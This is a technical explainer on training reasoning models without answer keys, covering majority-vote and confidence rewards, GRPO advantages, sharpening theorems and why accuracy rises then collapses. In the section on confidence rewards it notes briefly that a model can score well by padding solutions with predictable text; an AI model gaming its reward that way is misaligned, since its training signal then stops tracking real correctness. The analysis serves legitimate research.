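# Robustness and Brittleness of Reasoning Models Trained on Their Own Outputs Without Ground Truth

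## What is label-free training of a reasoning model?

Label-free training is a way to improve a language model's reasoning without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times. A program scores the attempts, either by comparing them with each other or by measuring how much probability the model gave to its own words, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers also call the approach unsupervised reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from internal feedback. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models of up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on mathematics problems. At first, accuracy often rises about as fast as it does with an answer key. After more training, some models give nearly the same solution every time, fail on harder problems and put high probability on wrong answers.

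### Training with an answer key

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question eight times can therefore produce eight different responses. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. A *sample* here means one complete response, including both the chain of thought and the final answer.

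Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples. In the ordinary version, called ground-truth training, a program extracts the final answer from each sample and compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The program does not check the chain of thought, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a clear one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make samples with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

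Better than which average? An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that this network is commonly about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. GRPO draws a group of *n* samples for the same problem and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

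$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the *advantage* of sample *i*. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the sample, and a negative one lowers it. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model, and it usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference copy. The formula has no term for correctness, so any rule that assigns numbers to samples can supply the rewards.

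### One training step without the key

Suppose a model produces eight samples for one problem, and the final answers are 12 (five times), 15 (twice) and 9 (once). With no reference answer to hand, the simplest substitute is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, take the most frequent answer in the group, $\hat a$, as a *pseudo-label*, meaning an answer that the training treats as correct, and define the majority-vote reward as

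$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat a$ is 12, so the rewards are 1 for five samples and 0 for three. Their mean is 0.625, and their standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. The five samples that ended in 12 each get an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and the other three each get (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The update makes the five chains of thought more probable and the other three less probable.

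At no stage did the true answer matter. Running the same eight samples through GRPO with an answer key gives a different result for each possible truth:

| Source of the reward | Each "12" (five samples) | Each "15" (two samples) | The "9" (one sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, whatever the truth | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Answer key, truth is 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Answer key, truth is 15 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
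| Answer key, truth is 9 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Answer key, truth is something else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the correct answer is 12, voting and checking against the answer key give identical updates. If it is 15, voting makes the only two correct solutions less likely and five wrong ones more likely. In the last row, none of the eight samples is correct. The answer key gives them all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Voting still picks an answer and rewards the wrong samples that gave it.

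In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with rewards from the answer key and once with rewards from the majority vote. They show that the two updates can differ only through problems whose majority answer is wrong. In one batch of 256 problems, the answer key gave a training signal only on the 164 that drew a mixture of right and wrong samples. The vote still gave a signal on many of the other 92. The harm from a wrong vote is less obvious than the table suggests, because a single update adds up the contributions of the whole batch.

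The "majority" vote is really a plurality vote, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, so three votes out of eight can be enough if no other answer gets more than two. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, leave samples with no readable final answer out of the vote and drop the problem if no sample has one. When all eight samples agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem stops contributing to training, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The pseudo-label can also change during training, because the updated model votes again each time the problem comes up.

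### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, while the other main family of rewards does not. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes ensemble-based rewards, which come from agreement across several samples, from certainty-based rewards, which come from the model's confidence along a single sample. *DE-Venus* (2026) classifies rewards in nearly the same way, according to whether they involve a target answer.

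Three certainty rewards account for much of the work. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the model gives token *v* at position *t*, $y_t$ for the token actually drawn there, *T* for the number of tokens in the sample and *V* for the size of the vocabulary. Then:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

$$\text{negative token-level entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

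$$\text{sequence probability} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses negative entropy as the reward. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this reward is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

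Entropy and self-certainty often rank samples alike, but they can disagree. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position, and 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001 and 0.0001 at another. The entropies (with natural logarithms) are about 0.17 and 0.70, so the entropy reward ranks the first position higher, as most people would. Self-certainty is about 2.08 and 3.57, so it ranks the second position higher, even though the model is evenly split between two tokens there. This happens because the self-certainty formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, which lets the near-zero probabilities dominate the sum. The entropy reward therefore favours a single clear choice at each step, while self-certainty favours giving the unlikely tokens probabilities close to zero. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because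 earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy and similar measures.

Using sequence probability as a reward favours short solutions regardless of content, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.99, a 100-token solution scores 0.37 and a 500-token solution scores 0.007. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter answers after training models on this quantity, but does not measure the shortening formally. Averaging over the tokens removes the length penalty, but a model can then score well by padding its solution. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), predictable, repetitive padding lowers the averaged entropy.

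Li and colleagues derived their reward from voting. The chance that two independently drawn samples are identical is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses, which equals the average probability of a sample. Raising the average probability therefore raises the chance that two samples match. However, the entire response must match, which is a much stricter requirement than agreement in a vote. In the eight-sample example, the five samples that end in 12 agree fully in the vote, but they may reach 12 by five different routes, which would make them different responses when computing sequence probability.

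To train on any of these rewards, one uses the score as $r_i$ in the GRPO formula. Certainty scores are continuous and almost never tie exactly, so even when all eight samples in a group have the same final answer, some get positive advantages and others get negative ones. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences between the scores. Certainty rewards therefore keep updating the model on unanimous problems, where voting provides no training signal because every sample gets the same reward.

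Rewards based on a model's own confidence push it towards lower entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *No Free Lunch* for self-certainty, token-level entropy and a length-averaged version of sequence probability, though two of the three proofs rely on simplifying assumptions about the model. Researchers call the effect *sharpening*, meaning that outputs the model already favoured become more probable, whether or not they are correct. Whether sharpening helps depends on how well the model's confidence tracked correctness before training, and Yang and colleagues caution that a probable or low-entropy response is not necessarily correct.

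### Large problem sets and test-time training

Developers use the same rewards for two different purposes. The first is to train a model on a large collection of problems in the hope that it also improves on new ones. Shafayat and colleagues did this with training sets that included DAPO, which holds 17,398 mathematics problems, mostly from a website where students prepare for competitions. They measured accuracy on separate competition exams.

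*Test-time training*, by contrast, updates the model on the very questions it has to answer, without their answers. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each of their test sets and then scored the model on those same questions. The test set can be very small. When He and colleagues compared test-time training with training on a large dataset, they used a 40-problem competition paper for the former and DAPO for the latter. The appeal of test-time training is that the model can adapt to the questions it receives. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with conventional training, which fixes the parameters before deployment, so the model cannot adjust when users start asking different kinds of question.

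The results mean different things for the two uses. A higher score after test-time training measures improvement on the questions the model practised on. Testing whether the model reasons better in general requires questions outside that set.

### Origins

The ideas behind label-free training are older than reasoning models. He and colleagues trace them to work on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation, which trains a classifier to give decisive predictions on unlabelled examples. In 2013 Lee proposed pseudo-labels, which train a classifier on its own most probable category as if that category were correct. Both methods assume that the boundary between two categories should run through regions where examples are sparse. A later method called Tent applied entropy minimisation at test time, to classifiers given data unlike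 their training data. Prabhudesai and colleagues regard Tent as the closest predecessor of their own method.

Language models offered a new source of pseudo-labels: the most common answer among many sampled solutions. Researchers found that returning this answer, a technique called self-consistency, is more accurate on mathematics problems than a single attempt. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own chains of thought, keeping those that had led to the majority answer. Shafayat and colleagues report that work of this kind typically stopped after one or a few rounds.

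In 2025, researchers put the vote inside a reinforcement-learning loop, with fresh samples and fresh pseudo-labels at every step. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt that grouped answers by meaning. TTRL followed in April and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. A month later, Shafayat and colleagues published Self-Rewarded Training, which uses the same reward. It roughly matched ground-truth training on two of their three training sets, but on DAPO, performance peaked and then declined. Confidence rewards appeared in the same few months. For example, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* used negative entropy as the only reward.

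### Why people want it

Answer keys take a lot of work to produce. In mathematics, someone has to work out and verify each solution, and in programming, as Zhao and colleagues point out, someone has to write a thorough set of tests. Even an automated checker needs a reference answer for every new problem. Unlabelled questions, however, are plentiful. Shafayat and colleagues observe that ordinary reinforcement learning already draws 16 to 64 samples per problem, so the vote can use these samples with little extra computation.

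The more ambitious motive is to keep improving models that approach or exceed human experts. He et al. argue that reliable reference answers become harder to obtain at that level, and Shafayat et al. imagine training on problems whose solutions no human knows. If a model could improve on such problems using only its own outputs, the supply of expert labour would no longer limit progress.

Despite this motive, nearly all the evidence for the method comes from problems with known answers, where people need it least. Researchers withhold the answers during training and use them only for scoring, because otherwise they could not tell whether the training had worked. A developer who had no answers would have no direct way to notice a model going wrong.

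### Robust, brittle, and three measures of accuracy

Here, a model is *robust* if its accuracy holds up when problems are harder, reworded or from another subject. It is *brittle* if it does well on problems like those in its training set but fails under such changes.

Three measures recur in the experiments. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. *Majority accuracy* is the share of problems for which the most common sampled answer is correct.

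They can move in different directions, as in the earlier example of eight samples. Suppose training continues until every sample ends in 12. If 12 is right, the share of correct samples rises from 62.5% to 100%, and the majority vote stays right. If the right answer is 15, that share falls from 25% to zero, and the model no longer finds the answer however many times it is sampled. Majority accuracy doesn't change, because the vote was already wrong.

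## Why does rewarding agreement narrow a model's answers?

A majority-vote reward favours whichever answer the model already gives most often. Each update makes that answer more common, so it tends to win the next vote by a larger margin. He et al. proved that, for a single problem and under two assumptions, the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. The theorem explains why other answers disappear, but not why a model would also lose different ways of reaching the same answer, which has other causes.

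### One update on one problem

The derivation starts from a standard objective that weighs reward against drift from a reference copy of the model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the reference copy gives to a complete response *y*, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability after the update. The update should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

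The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best $\pi$, set the derivative for each response to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the total probability at 1:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta+\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

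Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the update multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the rest alone, and then rescales everything. If *p* is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

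Put another way, each update multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by $e^{1/\beta}$.

Take β = 1 and a problem on which the model gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Repeating the full update, each time with the latest model as the reference, gives:

| Full updates | A (majority) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
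| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

These numbers are the same whichever answer is correct. If A is correct, pass@1 on this problem rises from 40% to 93%. If B is correct, pass@1 falls from 35% to 4%, and the chance that at least one of eight samples contains the correct answer falls from 97% to 28%.

### The theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that *p* converges to 1 when this process continues indefinitely. They assume *majority stability*, meaning the vote picks the same answer at every step, and *effective learning*, meaning every update raises *p*.

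The proof requires a stronger version of effective learning than the main text states, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 keeps rising but approaches only 0.5. The appendix therefore assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. That fraction also determines how quickly the probability approaches 1. With full updates and β = 1, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by 0.37 at each step. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the factor is about 0.94, and a tenfold reduction takes about 35 steps.

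Majority stability is easiest to defend when each vote uses many samples. Suppose a model gives only two answers, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. In a group of eight samples, the less likely answer wins outright about 26% of the time and ties another 26%. A few early wins could put it ahead permanently, so when groups are small, luck can help decide which of two closely matched answers takes over.

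To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, using four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They drew 1,024 samples per step instead of the usual eight, which made the vote far more stable. On all four problems, the most common answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. That share began between about 7% and 15% and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50, so an answer can take over even when few samples give it at first.

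### What the reference copy changes

The theorem depends on replacing the reference at every step. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the optimum in the example would be 0.64, and training would not push beyond it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, concludes more generally that any positive penalty for moving away from a fixed reference prevents total collapse, though the model can still end up arbitrarily close to it.

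In practice the penalty is often too weak to change the optimum much. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.005 in experiments with certainty rewards. At that value, a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{200}$, or roughly $10^{87}$, so even with a fixed reference the optimal model is virtually certain to give that answer. In a short run, small gradient steps keep the model from reaching that optimum.

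The theorem can also be applied approximately to He and colleagues' default runs, which had no KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues' appendix derives the connection using the natural policy gradient, a version of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the model's output probabilities change. One such step solves the same optimisation problem, with the current model as the reference and the step size in place of 1/β. The β in the theorem can therefore describe how large the updates are, even when training has no explicit penalty. The match is approximate because real training uses neither exact natural gradients nor a separate parameter for every response.

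He et al. also tested the formula for a fixed reward in an extreme case. They drew eight samples for each of 1,024 problems, computed the votes once, and updated the model 1,024 times on the same rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three competition exams fell to zero. The theorem covers training on a single problem, so it cannot explain this effect on other problems.

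### Losing answers and losing methods

Suppose the model reaches answer A with probability 0.40, using three methods: algebra (0.20), a diagram (0.15) and trial and error (0.05). The majority-vote reward is 1 for all three, so the full update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. When A reaches a probability of 1, the methods have probabilities of 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. Algebra is still four times as likely as trial and error, and trial and error is more common than before training.

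In the theorem's limit, individual chains of thought that lead to the majority answer also keep their probabilities relative to one another. The theorem therefore predicts a model that always gives the same answer but reaches it in as many different ways as it originally did. The prediction of a single answer fits the results of *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which counted the distinct final answers per problem while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Under majority voting, the count quickly fell towards one. The chains become alike as well, and explaining that requires looking at what the idealised update leaves out.

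Ordinary gradient steps already treat equally rewarded responses unequally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then plain gradient ascent on the expected reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

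The theorem is about outcomes, but the same calculation applies to methods that earn the same reward. In the example, the average reward is 0.40, so every method that leads to A has an excess of 0.60. The push is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for algebra and 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 for trial and error. Algebra gains more than trial and error even though both earn the same reward and there is no sampling noise.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but when rewards are equal, the ratios grow more slowly than the exponential rate they describe. As A's probability rises, the average reward approaches 1 and the excess shrinks, falling to 0.05 when A's probability reaches 0.95. The gap between the methods keeps widening, but more and more slowly.

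Sampling adds to the imbalance, because training can only reinforce methods that the model samples. A method with a probability of 5% appears in about 34% of groups of eight samples, and one with a probability of 1% in about 8%. When a method is absent, the update reinforces others and its own probability tends to fall. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that for two equally rewarded solutions, the expected change in their log-ratio favours the more probable one and is proportional to the gap between their probabilities. Even when three correct outputs in a toy environment started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one was over-represented by chance, until that output had nearly all the probability.

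Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of rare solutions as irreversible, but their own formula implies that recovery is unlikely rather than impossible. A solution with a probability of 0.1% still has about a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight samples.

The objective does not reward a model for recovering a method it has stopped using. Without a KL penalty, a model that always uses algebra earns the same expected reward as one that divides its samples equally among three methods, provided that every sample ends in the rewarded answer. Lochab and colleagues prove this for rewards from an answer key. Majority voting likewise gives equal reward to all chains that reach the majority answer, including wrong ones. Equal rewards do not themselves narrow the range of methods, but they leave the imbalances from gradient steps and sampling uncorrected.

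These pressures on the chains also arise in training with labels. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many algorithms in this family naturally reduce entropy, and with it the variety of responses that the model explores. Label-free training adds the risk that the surviving method leads to the wrong answer.

Certainty rewards go further, because they do distinguish between chains with the same final answer. Take the average log-probability per token as the reward. For a response of *T* tokens, He and colleagues' formula for the optimum becomes

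$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)^{\,1+\frac{1}{\beta T}}$$

if the current model serves as the reference and the reward is held fixed during the update. With β = 0.005 and responses of 200 tokens, the exponent is 2. Consider two 200-token solutions that end in the same answer, one of them four times as probable as the other. A full update squares the ratio to 16 to 1, and the next one squares it again to 256 to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, the same idealised updates would leave it at 4 to 1.

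He and colleagues argue that other confidence rewards sharpen in a similar way, but they only sketch a proof. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty.

### Do the penalties for dissent explode?

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation for the narrowing, as part of the case for their method, which checks the majority answer with a proof checker. It starts from the GRPO advantages. If a share *v* of the samples gives the majority answer, the mean reward is *v* and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, so

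$$A_{\text{majority}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{dissent}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

As *v* approaches 1, the advantage for majority answers goes to zero and the penalty for other answers goes to minus infinity. Chen and colleagues conclude that these unbounded penalties suppress exploration and cause entropy to collapse.

The formulas are right, but they describe the penalty per dissenting sample, and the number of dissenting samples falls at the same time. For a group of eight:

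| Samples with the majority answer | Advantage of each | Penalty for each dissenter | Sum of all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −3.87 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no dissenters | 0 |

The first row assumes that the four other samples do not all agree, or that a tie-breaking rule has settled the vote. In a group of *n* samples, the penalties and the positive advantages each add up to $n\sqrt{v(1-v)}$ in magnitude. Both totals are largest when the group is evenly split, shrink as agreement grows, and reach zero when all the samples agree.

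An individual penalty cannot diverge in a real group either. The penalty is largest for a single dissenter, where its size is $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 2.65 for eight samples and 7.94 for 64. Dissenters also become rare as the majority answer becomes more likely. Once that answer has a probability of 0.99, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any dissenter.

The argument is still partly right. Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO's penalty for a lone dissenter about three times what it would be if GRPO only subtracted the mean (2.65 instead of 0.875), so a surviving minority answer is suppressed harder. The penalty also applies to every token in the dissenting sample, including opening steps that it shares with other samples. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) points out that incorrect responses often share long openings with correct ones, so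 penalising failures also lowers the probability of valid chains. Under majority voting, the dissenter may even be the correct response. But the answers would narrow even without an explosion, because the vote always pushes towards the majority and nothing in it pushes back, even as the push fades.

### Why entropy falls

A formula that Liu and then Cui and colleagues derived in 2025 connects updates like these to entropy. For a model with one adjustable score per option, a small natural-gradient step of size η changes the entropy *H* by approximately

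$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

where the covariance runs over the options *a*, weighted by their probabilities. If the options that are already likely tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If unlikely options have the high advantages, entropy rises.

The formula applies to the choice of a token at one position, but the eight samples from the previous section illustrate it if we treat each final answer as a single option. The answers 12, 15 and 9 had shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. With majority-vote advantages, the covariance is about +0.56, so entropy falls. If the advantages come from an answer key instead and the true answer is 15, the covariance is about −0.28, and entropy rises because the update moves probability from a common answer to a rarer one.

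Ground-truth training can therefore widen the distribution of final answers when a minority answer is correct. As long as the majority vote picks the most probable answer, rewarding that answer cannot widen the distribution, because it already has the highest probability. This is consistent with the results of He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base both ways and found that entropy fell faster under majority voting.

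The formula explains the direction in which a reward pushes entropy more reliably than it predicts the change at each training step. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy during training and found generally weak correlations. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than those used in practice. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the covariance of individual tokens over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a small fraction of them dominated the total, so an average over all tokens can depend on a few extreme ones.

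Certainty rewards lower entropy more directly. The proofs by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, work differently for each of the three rewards:

- **Negative token-level entropy.** The expected reward is the model's own entropy with a minus sign, so maximising one means minimising the other.
- **Average log-probability.** The advantage rises with the log-probability of the response. The covariance in the formula is then essentially the covariance of a quantity with itself, which is positive unless all responses are equally likely.
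- **Self-certainty.** The gradient for each token's score is its probability minus 1/*V*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Tokens with above-average probability go up and the rest go down.

In the four-token example from the previous section, this gradient is +0.72 for the leading token at the first position and −0.24 for each of the others. At the second position, it is about +0.25 for each of the two leading tokens and −0.25 for each of the other two, so it does not separate the two leaders.

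This calculation differentiates the self-certainty formula directly. GRPO instead uses the reward only to score finished samples, so it increases certainty by favoring the samples that score higher. A chain that pauses at an uncertain point to consider an alternative scores worse than one that continues without pausing, even if both reach the same answer.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

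He and colleagues looked for sharpening in individual problems by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, each in a separate run of 100 passes with eight samples per pass. The reward was the average log-probability per token, so the experiment tests sharpening under a certainty reward, not the majority-vote theorem. At each stage they checked the model's *greedy* response, which takes the most probable token at every position, and whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was correct.

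The model's confidence in its greedy answer rose in all 25 runs. In 22 of them, the answer's correctness did not change. In the other three, two problems went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

The flips show that a model's initial preference is not always its greedy answer. On the two problems that improved, the greedy response was wrong at first, but the highest-scoring sample was usually correct, and training moved the model towards it. On the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong. The reward is higher for responses with a higher average probability per token, and taking the likeliest token at each step does not always produce the response with the highest average. Sharpening can therefore correct a mistake when the samples already include a correct solution that scores better than the greedy answer.

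Three flips in 25 problems is a rate of 12%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and it could differ for another model or reward. Ordinary training runs also differ from training on one problem at a time because an update for one problem can change the answers to others.

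## Why does accuracy rise at first and later collapse?

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others. This explains much of the early rise in accuracy and probably the later fall. Within a single update, votes for wrong answers push the parameters in largely unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so the update is close to the one an answer key would give. But over hundreds of updates, a slight push towards the same answer on every problem can build up until the model gives that answer to every question. Researchers have measured the cancelling in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The explanation for the build-up rests mainly on a mathematical model and experiments with a very small network.

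### The pattern

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes, using 16 problems per step and 32 samples per problem. They tested it on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. Early in training, it was about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers. Its accuracy peaked at about double the original model's with each of the three training sets they used.

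On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that ground-truth training eventually reached. It then fell, while ground-truth training kept improving. As accuracy fell, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. At 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover about 9,600 of DAPO's 17,398 problems, so the decline began before the model had trained on any problem twice.

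The timing of the collapse varied with the training set. On the 12,000 easier problems of the MATH training set, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes. On 919 past AIME problems, it held up for ten passes, or about 570 steps. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards (majority voting and four certainty rewards) and tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size per update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most helpful settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the settings affect when a model collapses but not whether it does. That is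 a strong conclusion to draw from one base model and one training set, and Shafayat and colleagues' run on past AIME problems had not collapsed when it ended. But *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained on MATH.

### How much of the rise is sharpening?

Part of the rise occurs because a model's majority answer is usually right more often than a single sample. Suppose 50% of a model's samples are correct, but its majority answer is correct on 70% of problems. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, as the sharpening theorem describes, pass@1 rises from 50% to 70%.

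Accuracy should then stop rising, because sharpening each problem separately cannot fix a wrong majority. Yet some models have gone past this limit. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Training raised the model's majority accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2%, and even its pass@1 ended above 66.4%.

Wilson and colleagues found the same kind of improvement on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base initially had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as would change by chance when drawing new samples. Only 4.4% of the initially correct majorities became wrong. The model never voted on these problems during training, so the corrections must have come from parameter changes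 made for other problems.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction for changing the parameters that makes the problem's rewarded samples more probable. Training adds these gradients and takes one step along the sum. Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sample, so they could compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same samples.

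They found that a problem's own gradient has very little influence on how the model's output on that problem changes. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, it accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change, depending on the model. The rest came from the other problems in the batch. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but they estimate that the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

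For this to work, the errors must not add up. If *B* gradients have typical length *s*, and ρ measures how closely they align with each other on average, then the length of their sum satisfies

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\rVert^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)$$

If 256 gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average alignment ρ is 0 and their sum has length 16. With ρ = 0.022, the length is about 41, because even a faint common direction adds up across a batch. Wilson and colleagues measured this alignment for ground-truth gradients on problems where the majority was right. The errors, meaning the differences between the vote's gradients and the answer key's, had an average alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The useful part of the update therefore grows faster than the errors as batches get larger.

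A direct comparison of the two updates uses their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. But a raw cosine is misleading here. Even two ground-truth updates, computed from different halves of the same set of problems, had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because so much of each gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this with

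$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where *X* is the cosine between a majority-vote update on one half and a ground-truth update on the other, *Y* is the cosine between two ground-truth updates, and *Z* is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. Across five Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, *c* was between 0.997 and 1.013. (Sampling error can take the estimate above 1.) The estimates are not equally precise. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 95% interval starts at 0.92, which would still allow an angle of about 23 degrees between the two directions.

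The corrected cosine is the value that very large batches would approach. In the batches examined, the angle between the vote's update and the ground-truth update was about 22 degrees before training and 14 degrees at step 20.

To separate the number of errors from their direction, the researchers also corrupted correct rewards on purpose. They flipped some at random and others according to response length, marking the longest correct samples as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. All the corrected cosines below come from the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base samples:

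| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

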